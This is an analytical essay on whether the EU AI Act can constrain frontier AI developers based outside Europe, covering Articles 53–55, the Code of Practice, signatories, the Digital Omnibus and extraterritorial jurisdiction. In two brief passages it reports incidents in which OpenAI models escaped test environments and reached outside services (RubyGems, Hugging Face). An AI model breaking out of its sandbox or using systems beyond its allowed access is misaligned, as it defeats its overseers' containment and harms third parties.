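# Can the EU AI Act Bind Frontier AI Developers Based Outside Europe?

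## The companies, the law and the argument from location

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions have taken effect in stages since then. Much of the Act governs uses of AI and sorts them by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a set of "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate part governs the underlying AI models. This part matters most to the companies building the most capable models, and the EU has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

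Those companies, called *frontier developers*, build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. The Act uses different terms. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. Its *provider* is the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. *Placing on the market* means making the model available on the EU market for the first time, which brings the provider under the Act. Some general-purpose models are capable enough to count as *models with systemic risk*, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must document their general-purpose models, and for those with systemic risk they must also assess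 the dangers and maintain safeguards.

The *AI Office*, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises these providers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and that companies that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A 36-person unit uses these powers. The Office can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

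The legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. This makes it *extraterritorial regulation*, meaning rules that apply to people or companies outside the territory of the authority that made them. The text of the Act therefore applies to OpenAI. The dispute is over how much the Act can constrain companies whose engineers, computers and governments are mostly outside the EU.

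### The argument, step by step

In September 2026 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading AI labs together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided about her vision of Europe's role, with sceptics pointing out that most leading developers are based outside Europe.

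That's true, but it isn't yet an argument. Japanese carmakers have their base outside Europe too, and they meet European safety standards when they want to sell cars there. Getting from "the developers are foreign" to "the rules bind them only weakly" takes several more steps. Written out, they look like this:

1. The developers that matter are private and foreign.
2. The Act misses much of what they do.
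3. The AI Office cannot check what they tell it.
4. The Act's penalties do not bite.
5. Developers can withhold their models from Europe.
6. Changes that developers make for Europe stay in Europe.
7. Home governments can shield the developers from the EU, or overrule it.

A sceptic doesn't need all seven premises. Premises 2 to 7 are mostly separate ways for the law to fail, so the argument could still count against the law if a couple of them were false. Some of them also interact. A fine of 3% of turnover deters a company only if it wants to keep selling in Europe, so premise 4 is stronger if premise 5 is true. Premises 5 and 6, however, are in tension, because the more cheaply a developer can make a separate version for Europe, the less reason it has to stay out of the market.

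The most direct statement of the sceptical view is an essay on the forum LessWrong, *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*. It says that fines, audits and transparency mandates all assume Europe still has some lever over companies that refuse to comply, and it doubts that the lever exists. Its evidence is dependence. Three American companies hold roughly 70% of the European cloud market, and the EU spends an estimated €264 billion a year on American technology, which in the essay's picture makes Europe a tenant trying to enforce rules against its landlord. (The €264 billion cuts both ways, though. Europe's dependence is also revenue that American companies would rather not lose.)

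The Recursive's *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* makes a related argument from history. EU privacy and competition rules shaped how companies behaved worldwide because those companies wanted access to the European market, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". The article argues that frontier AI is different because it depends on chips and data centres that are hard to replicate, and whoever controls those can cut Europe off.

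The Commission holds the opposite view. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reports. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) says the EU insists that the threat of massive fines or even bans makes the Act powerful enough. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has called the Act a strong basis for dealing with misbehaving AI agents and promised to keep enforcing it despite American resistance to international rules. Some of the press agrees. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said the August date made Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

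Many people hold views somewhere in between. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, including the power to recall dangerous models. But he said the Commission must give it the political backing, money and expertise to use them. If he is right, much of the weakness would remain even if every frontier developer were based in Europe.

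### Are the developers foreign?

Nearly all frontier AI developers are based outside Europe. The table shows each place's number of notable AI models from 2025, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and its share of the world's AI chips, measured by computing power, from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026).

| | Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | Share of AI computing power, 2026 (EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute) |
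|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 72% |
| China | 30 | 9.9% |
| South Korea | 5 | 0.4% |
| European Union | 1 (France) | 5.1% |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1.2% |

The model counts come from a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, choosing models for advances in the state of the art, historical significance or citations, so it doesn't cover every model. Epoch AI assigns a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, and it counts research from DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, under Google. Attributing more models to Britain wouldn't raise the EU's count, because Britain is outside the EU.

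Other counts of leading models give much the same result. Soumaya Keynes writes in *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (The Straits Times, 2026) that just one of the 64 leading large language models is European. The gap is smaller under a looser definition. For "large-scale" models, EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute give the EU 0.06 per million people and the United States 0.65, a ratio of about eleven to one instead of fifty. So Europeans do build large models, but rarely leading ones. *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026) covers a warning to Brussels from 59 European founders and scientists, and its title summarizes their complaint.

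The chip figures may even overstate Europe's position, because they show where computing power is located, not who owns it. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a chip in a European data centre may well belong to one of them. The American lead is also still growing. 何 (2026), writing in the Taiwanese press in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that the United States took 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026.

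"Foreign" covers two different groups of companies, American and Chinese. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% as of March 2026, so China is also a centre of frontier development. But Epoch AI estimate that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. An argument about what a developer stands to lose in Europe might work for one group and fail for the other.

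The main European case is Mistral, a French company that releases many of its models openly. The LessWrong essay calls it Europe's lone frontier lab and adds that it is a fraction of the size of its American rivals. It is doubtful that Mistral still counts as a frontier developer. 陈 (2026), in *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会*, a report for the Chinese outlet Guancha, places it clearly behind the best Chinese open models. A Chinese outlet may favour that comparison, but the report also gives stronger evidence. Ecosia, a Berlin search company with good reason to prefer a European supplier, dropped Mistral in October 2026 for better-performing open models. Ecosia's founder, Christian Kroll, cited repeated technical problems and said the company was disappointed with the quality. One customer's decision doesn't settle how good Mistral's models are, but Mistral is at best a weak exception to premise 1.

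The premise probably won't go out of date soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of AI computing power at roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025, and projects that it will rise to 8% in 2028 before falling to slightly above 5% in 2031. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants 15% by 2030, which would mean roughly tripling Europe's share of a fast-growing total. Private investment doesn't suggest that this will happen. 陈 cites Stanford figures of $21 billion for Europe in 2025 and $285.9 billion for the United States. Keynes mentions the idea that the EU could catch up by spending roughly €800 billion over three years on a frontier model, and compares it to a weekend jogger's dreams of the Olympics.

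Premise 1 leaves out demand. Although Europe is a small producer of AI, Europeans use generative AI slightly more than Americans do (109% of the American level, on a Microsoft estimate), and their businesses adopt AI at the same rate as American ones, according to figures from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute. The Act's duties attach to placing a model on the European market rather than building one there, so the customer figures bear on the EU's leverage at least as much as the producer figures do.

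### Are they private?

The word has two meanings here, and they matter to a regulator in different ways.

Almost all frontier developers are private companies, in the sense that no state runs them. Industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42 of them. This mostly helps the EU, because a company has European customers and contracts it wants to keep and can't claim sovereign immunity from a fine. If a foreign defence ministry ran the leading lab, the EU would be negotiating with it rather than enforcing rules against it. But a company decides what to build and how fast for commercial reasons, and it tells outsiders little about either unless the law requires it to.

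In the other sense, a private company is one whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange. This describes fewer and fewer of the labs, though sceptics sometimes seem to have it in mind when they call them closed and unaccountable. Google's parent company, Meta and Alibaba have been listed for years. Anthropic joined them on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press described as the biggest public offering ever.

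A stock-market listing helps a regulator a little. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, so the turnover from which the Commission would calculate a fine is public. It also has to warn investors about serious legal risks, so an investigation can hurt it before any fine is imposed. An unlisted company publishes far less. But the Act imposes the same duties on both, and the AI Office can demand the same documents from both. Investor disclosures also contain little about what a model did in a safety test.

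So premise 1 holds if "private" means "not run by a state". But this is less of an obstacle to EU regulation than it sounds, because private developers are easier to regulate than state-run ones, and the EU has regulated foreign companies in other industries. The argument depends mainly on the other six premises, which the sections below test.

### Four levels of "effective"

Whether those premises succeed depends on what one wants the law to achieve, and people who argue about the Act often want different things from it. These aims can be separated into four levels.

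*The law covers the developer.* At a minimum, a binding law gives some authority the legal right to impose duties on the company and to punish it for ignoring them. The Act does this in the ordinary case of an American company selling a model in Europe. The law is less settled for a model still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to such a model.

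*The developer complies on paper.* It files the reports, publishes the summaries and signs the relevant documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice, the voluntary document of July 2025 that providers can follow to show that they meet their duties. But a developer covered by the Act may not comply even on paper. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, an outside software service.

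*The developer's conduct changes.* It does something it wouldn't have done without the law. In August 2026 Anthropic explained how it was now watermarking Claude's text by nudging the model's choice of words so that software can later recognise the output. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who thinks the underlying rule is a mistake, describes this as compliance with the Act that looks broader than the Act requires. The change goes beyond paperwork, though it may not make anyone safer.

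*Risk falls, in Europe or everywhere.* A company can change its conduct without reducing risk. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider ordered to restrict a model can say that it has shut the model down and is using a different one. Some dangers also don't depend on where a company sells its product. Stan recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A safeguard on the version of ChatGPT that Europeans use wouldn't have stopped this, because the models were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

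The premises are objections to the Act at different levels. Premise 2 concerns its coverage. If premise 3 is true, Brussels can't tell whether a developer has changed its conduct or complied only on paper, and premises 4 and 5 suggest that a developer has little reason to do more than comply on paper. Under premise 6, risk may decrease in Europe but not elsewhere. Premise 7 can undo progress at any level, since a home government can forbid what the EU requires.

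In much of the public dispute, the two sides seem to be talking about different levels. When the Commission says that it has everything in place, it is describing legal powers, which is a claim about coverage and, at a stretch, paper compliance. The sceptics are mostly talking about conduct and risk. Both could be right, in which case the Act would cover every frontier developer selling in Europe but change little of what they do.

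## What the AI Act asks of frontier developers

The AI Act's core requirements for frontier developers are in Article 53, which covers every general-purpose model, and Article 55, which adds duties for models with systemic risk. Together, the two articles fill about two pages and are written in broad terms. Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, which no developer has to sign.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

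As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes systemic risk at a hundred times that amount of computing, so the test covers many models that are far from the frontier.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for providers of these models, as worded in July 2026. One is to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. This documentation covers the model's architecture, its training data, the energy it used, how it was trained and tested, and how it performed.

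Developers must also tell the companies that build on their models what the models do well and badly. A start-up that turns an OpenAI model into a hiring tool needs this information to meet its own duties under the Act. If the developer breaks the rules, the start-up can report it through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). This gives the AI Office possible sources of information inside Europe even when the developer is in California.

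The other two duties concern training data. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. A provider must have a copyright policy that includes finding and respecting those opt-outs. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, using the AI Office's template.

### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models. The risk must also be big enough to significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

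A model can enter this category in two ways, according to the *Article 51* page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that keeps a copy of the Act online. The first is to pass 10^25 operations in training. The second is for the Commission to designate a model below that threshold because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission needs this power because training compute doesn't measure what a model can do, and a developer that trains efficiently could build a very capable model while staying under the threshold.

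The threshold may also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 within a few years. The Commission can change the figure, and the Act obliges it to do so when the state of the art requires it. A year after the warning, the figure was still 10^25. If the experts were right, the AI Office's small team will have to divide its attention among many models that aren't especially dangerous, or argue with their providers about why they should be exempted.

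For models in the category, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page lists four further duties. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
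4. protect the model, and the physical infrastructure behind it, against cyberattack.

Two of these duties extend well outside Europe. Developers have to assess the risks of developing their models, and frontier developers do most of that work abroad. They also have to secure their data centres, which are mostly abroad too. The duties for a model that comes under the Act therefore aren't confined to the version Europeans use.

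Nothing in Article 55 says how much risk is too much.

### Open-source models

Several developers, including Mistral and the leading Chinese labs, publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces, which anyone can download and run. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from the first two duties in Article 53, which are to prepare technical documentation and to provide information to companies that build on the model. Open-source providers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative inside it, unlike other foreign providers.

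To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and usage. The Commission also reads the exemption as excluding models that the provider monetises. A provider that qualifies still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content.

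The most important limit on the open-source exemption is that it doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the safety duties by giving a frontier model away. But a capable open model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations keeps the exemption unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

### One model, from training run to release

The Code turns these broad duties into steps. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter covers those with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes each measure.

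Suppose an American developer has signed all three chapters. On 1 March it decides on a training run that will exceed 10^25 operations, and it plans to release the model in Europe on 1 September.

The developer has two weeks, until 15 March, to notify the Commission. It can argue in the same notification that the model won't match the most advanced models and shouldn't count as a systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold.

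Next the developer needs a *safety framework*, a written account of how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. A company with earlier frontier models will normally have one to update. If the developer notified the Commission on the last possible day, it must confirm the framework by 12 April and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Code also requires confirmation at least two weeks before release, but with a long training run the 12 April deadline comes first. The AI Office would therefore have the framework months before Europeans could use the model.

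The framework consists mainly of a set of *risk tiers*. One tier might be a model that can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The developer chooses the tiers and must justify them. They must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond anything the developer's models have reached. In the framework, the developer also describes the safeguards it would need for each tier, estimates when it will have a model that goes past the highest tier already reached, and names who inside the company is responsible for what.

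During training, the developer runs quick tests at *trigger points* it has set in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing or when more people get access to the model. A worrying result can lead to a fuller assessment.

The developer must always do that full assessment before release. It first identifies the risks, starting from a list in the Code. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's summary of the dangers covers cyberattacks, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, humans losing control of AI, and disasters involving nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material. The developer works out scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with its risk tiers, leaving a safety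 margin because tests can miss abilities and users can get round safeguards. If the risk is too high by its own criteria, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may go ahead only once it judges the risk acceptable.

The developer records the result in a *model report*, which it must give to the AI Office before releasing the model. The report covers the model's risks, safeguards and behavior, along with any outside evaluations. The developer must also have its technical documentation ready by 1 September. It doesn't have to wait for any approval from the AI Office.

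After release, the developer gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, including a variant with minimal safeguards, unless they already have access to an equally safe model. It promises not to take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. It also monitors how people use the model. If the model disrupts a power grid, for example, the developer must report it within two days. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year and repeats the full assessment if the model's use changes substantially.

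### What the public can read

Most of these documents go to the AI Office or stay with the developer.

| Document | Who receives it | Does the developer have to publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model over 10^25 | Commission | No |
| Safety framework | AI Office | A summary, when needed to reduce risk |
| Model report | AI Office | A summary, when needed to reduce risk |
| Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | No, but the Code encourages it |
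| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies, within 14 days of a request | No, but the Code encourages it |
| Copyright policy | No fixed recipient | No, but the Code encourages a summary |
| Summary of training content | The public | Yes |
| Incident reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |

The only document that every provider must publish covers training data and contains little about danger. A developer has to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report only "when needed", which leaves it considerable discretion, and it can skip them if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The Act also requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential.

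Developers do publish more than this. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI points to the system cards (reports on a model's testing and risks) it releases with major models, and to its public rules for how models should behave. But it was already publishing such documents before the Act's duties applied. A European who wants to know whether a developer kept to its framework mostly has to rely on the developer's account or trust the AI Office to check.

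### Who has signed the Code

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories and one partial signatory. The best-known developers missing from that list are in the last row of the table.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, WRITER, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
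| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not signed | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

In April the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September, eight of them, mostly small firms, were no longer on the list, and one new signatory had joined. None of the eight was a frontier developer.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code creates "legal uncertainties" and contains measures that go far beyond the Act (quoted in *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*). Kroet (2025) reports for Euronews that Meta also thinks the Code restricts innovation. Kaplan has a point about the Code's details. Article 55 of the Act, for example, doesn't mention free access for outside evaluators. But a company with this objection can decline to sign the Code and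 comply with the Act in another way, as Meta is supposed to be doing.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, accepted the chapter about dangerous capabilities but not the ones about documentation and copyright. As for China, the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signers, and no major Chinese developer had joined by September. The Code therefore gives the AI Office a routine channel to most of the American frontier but not to the Chinese one.

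Refusing to sign the Code doesn't remove any legal duty. The European Commission's second *General FAQ*, on signing the Code, says that a non-signer must report its measures to the AI Office and show why they are adequate, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. The Code therefore remains the benchmark even for companies that reject it. Non-signers may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

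Non-signers face these burdens only if the AI Office imposes them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that visibly heavier scrutiny of non-signers would give other companies a reason to sign and leave Meta with a clear choice. If the extra requests never come, Meta will have avoided a lot of paperwork with little downside. Signing is also a weak commitment, since a signatory can withdraw at any time.

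### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that developers bring to the EU market from that date, and enforcement became possible a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. These include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, which the Code's drafters then counted among the most advanced models. By 2027, both will be more than two years old and far behind the frontier.

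The European Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That allowance has ended, but the Commission's approach has changed less than that suggests. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The formal powers are for cases where these talks aren't enough.

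A few days before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Much of it loosens or delays the rules on uses of AI. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring software until December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

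The Omnibus extended deadlines for most companies but not for frontier developers. It did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the 10^25 threshold or the enforcement date.

The final law did make the AI Office the only supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. Christoph warned in May, when this was still a proposal, that the extra work would worsen the Office's staff shortage. The law says the Office should get "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget process.

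The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through a binding legal act. Lawmakers explained that such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption of conformity, so following the Code doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the law. The Commission could find that a developer kept every promise in the Code but still broke Article 55. That seems unlikely in practice, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code.

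### Do developers set their own standards?

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice largely sets its own safety rules. It writes its own safety framework, chooses the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are acceptable. OpenAI's version is based on its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, before the Act became law. A second document explains how the company's practices match the Code. The EU may therefore seem to have asked OpenAI only to describe what it was already doing.

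MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading AI companies want a still larger role, through industry-led safety standards. These could matter more than the Code, because complying with an official European standard creates a presumption of conformity, while complying with the Code does not. If developers wrote that standard, they would have much more legal protection than the Code gives them now.

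The main reply is that the Code calls for more than companies were doing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the safety chapter sets a minimum "far beyond current industry practices" and could improve safety if enough developers adopt it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares each measure in the third draft of the chapter with relevant passages from companies' public documents, and suggests that the drafters built partly on existing practice. Both findings can be true if different companies were each following some of the measures and none was following all of them. The Code would then change little for the most careful developers, but it could change quite a lot for the others.

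There is also a decent reason to let companies propose the thresholds. They know their models best, and a number fixed in law can go out of date quickly, as 10^25 may already have. The framework still has to be state of the art, which should become more demanding as other developers improve theirs, and the company has to defend its tiers to an authority that can read the whole document.

I think this reply answers the claim that developers can do as they please, but not the claim that they make the decisions. The Act requires a third party to assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale, but it doesn't require this for frontier models. If a developer sets a lax threshold, its model can still go on sale, and the AI Office must notice the problem and win the argument afterwards.

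## When the Act covers a developer outside the EU

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that much of what foreign developers do falls outside the Act. Testing it requires distinguishing two powers that people often confuse. *Prescriptive jurisdiction* is the power to make rules for conduct abroad, and *enforcement jurisdiction* is the power to act on those rules, for instance by searching an office or seizing documents. International law gives states a fair amount of freedom to make rules for foreigners, but it mostly limits enforcement to a state's own territory. EU inspectors therefore can't search a data centre in Texas unless the United States agrees.

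A company can therefore owe duties under EU law that the EU has trouble enforcing. Data protection is the usual precedent. AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026) summarises a 2024 paper by Michal Czerniawski, who found that regulators persistently struggled to enforce the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, outside the member states. Czerniawski expects the AI Act to be similarly hard to enforce, because both laws apply according to where a product or its effects end up. These enforcement problems bear on the premises about information and penalties, but not on Premise 2, which requires conduct that the Act's text doesn't cover.

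The EU can legislate for foreign companies. Its Court of Justice has upheld competition decisions against them for decades, and in the 2017 *Intel* case it accepted that EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad if the effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. The AI Act's reach over developers outside the EU depends on how much of this power lawmakers used when they wrote it.

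### Article 2 and "placing on the market"

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are based in the EU or in a third country. *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* (Ho-Dac, 2024) explains that the most powerful technology companies come from outside the EU, so lawmakers had to include them if they wanted fair competition within the industry and protection for people in Europe.

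Whether the Act covers a developer then depends almost entirely on what counts as making a model available on the EU market, because "placing on the market" means doing so for the first time. The Act defines *making available* as supplying the model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity. Payment isn't required, so a free chatbot counts as much as a paid one. The definition includes no condition about where the company has its headquarters, where it trained the model or where the servers are.

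The Commission explains how it reads these words in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that the guidelines aren't binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means. The guidelines may also change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found that the Commission changed its position on several points between the draft and the final text, and expects further revisions as the technology develops.

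Under the Commission's broad reading, a developer can place a model on the market by offering it through a software library, through an *API* (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model) or as a download. The Commission also counts building the model into a chatbot or phone app that the developer offers in the EU.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the Act can also cover a developer that sells only to American companies and ignores where their products are sold. Suppose an American lab sells access to its model to a software company in Chicago, which builds an app and sells it in Spain. On the Commission's reading, the lab has placed its model on the EU market unless it clearly excluded that market.

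Article 2 also covers foreign providers of AI *systems* (finished products built around a model) when people use the system's output in the EU, but this rule is of limited use against frontier developers. Ho-Dac gives the example of a European company that outsources work to a firm abroad, which runs an AI system and sends back the results. She doubts that foreign providers can foresee when this will happen to them. White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) lists this output test among the ways a provider can come under the Act. But the test mentions only systems, while the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to models. A lab therefore probably doesn't take on those duties just because someone in the EU uses a report that its model wrote elsewhere.

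### The representative in Europe

Article 54 gives the AI Office someone in the EU to contact about a foreign provider's models. Before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, the provider must appoint an *authorised representative* in the EU by written mandate.

The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. The Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider on any compliance question. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the Office why.

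These representatives may matter less than Mondaq's *A practical guide to the extraterritorial reach of the AI Act* suggests when it calls their role crucial. A lab with an Irish subsidiary can appoint the subsidiary, which is unlikely to report its parent company. The Act's fines for general-purpose models also fall on the provider, not the representative. Article 2 covers a provider even if it never appoints a representative, though failing to appoint one breaks another rule.

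### Copyright and training done abroad

The Act's copyright rule is lawmakers' most open attempt to attach a duty to work done in other countries. Copyright law is normally territorial, so American law governs copying on a server in California. But Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including its opt-outs for rightsholders.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply with the copyright obligation "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind its training take place, so the obligation applies even to a model trained entirely in California. Freshfields' *The AI Act calling for global compliance with EU copyright* highlights the reason, a level playing field. Without such a rule, a developer could train in a country with looser copyright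 law and then compete in Europe against companies that had respected the opt-outs.

However, this sentence is in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. Recital 106 appears to give Article 53 effect outside the EU, but *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that the article itself contains no such provision. In *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024), the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais thinks this defeats the argument for applying Article 53 outside the EU, citing Court of Justice cases holding that recitals can't directly create rights or duties. Quintais is "skeptical" that the provision could directly bind private companies outside the EU.

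Bristows' *Training AI models and extraterritorial application of copyright rules* makes the same objection and adds a practical one. The organisation that copies the works may not be the one that builds the model. LAION, for example, copies works to assemble large datasets that other organisations use for training. Article 53 doesn't apply to LAION because it doesn't provide a general-purpose model.

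On one reading, part of the rule is defensible because the Act sets a condition for selling in Europe rather than extending European copyright to California. The EU often sets conditions on how products sold there are made abroad. Its deforestation law, for example, keeps certain goods off the European market if producers cleared forest to grow them. On this reading, the condition comes from the binding words of Article 53, and the recital only explains them.

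This works for the duty to have a policy, but less well for what the policy must achieve. If EU copyright law doesn't govern copying in California, a developer can ignore every European opt-out and still say that it complied fully with that law. The AI Office would have to rely on the recital to answer this argument, and the recital may not be enough to support its position.

The EU hasn't resolved this. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), the drafters of the Code of Practice removed their references to Recital 106, and Quintais suggested that lawmakers delete the recital or that the Commission clarify it. MLex's *EU’s copyright, AI rules create extraterritorial gap, think tank report warns* (2025) describes a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. The brief warned that the recital could complicate enforcement while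 bringing rights holders little benefit. For now, the AI Office would have a weak case if it tried to punish a foreign developer for copying that was lawful where it happened.

The safety duties don't have this problem, because Article 55 itself is binding and requires providers to assess systemic risks that come from a model's development.

### A US model sold to Europeans online

In the ordinary case, an American company runs its model on American servers and lets Europeans use it through a website. The Act covers this company because the definition applies to supplying a model for use on the EU market, and someone who opens an account in Lyon and pays in euros is using it there. The company might argue that it never sends the model anywhere and that its customers come to it, but a court would have to ignore both the definition and the purpose of Article 2 to accept that argument.

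A company that genuinely blocks European users has not supplied its model to the EU market in any normal sense, even if a few get in by disguising their location. That would be harder to argue if the company knew that many Europeans were getting round the block and kept taking their money.

### Open weights on a US website

A developer might post its model's weights on an American website, where people in Europe download them. Downloads are one of the usual ways of placing a model on the market, even when they are free.

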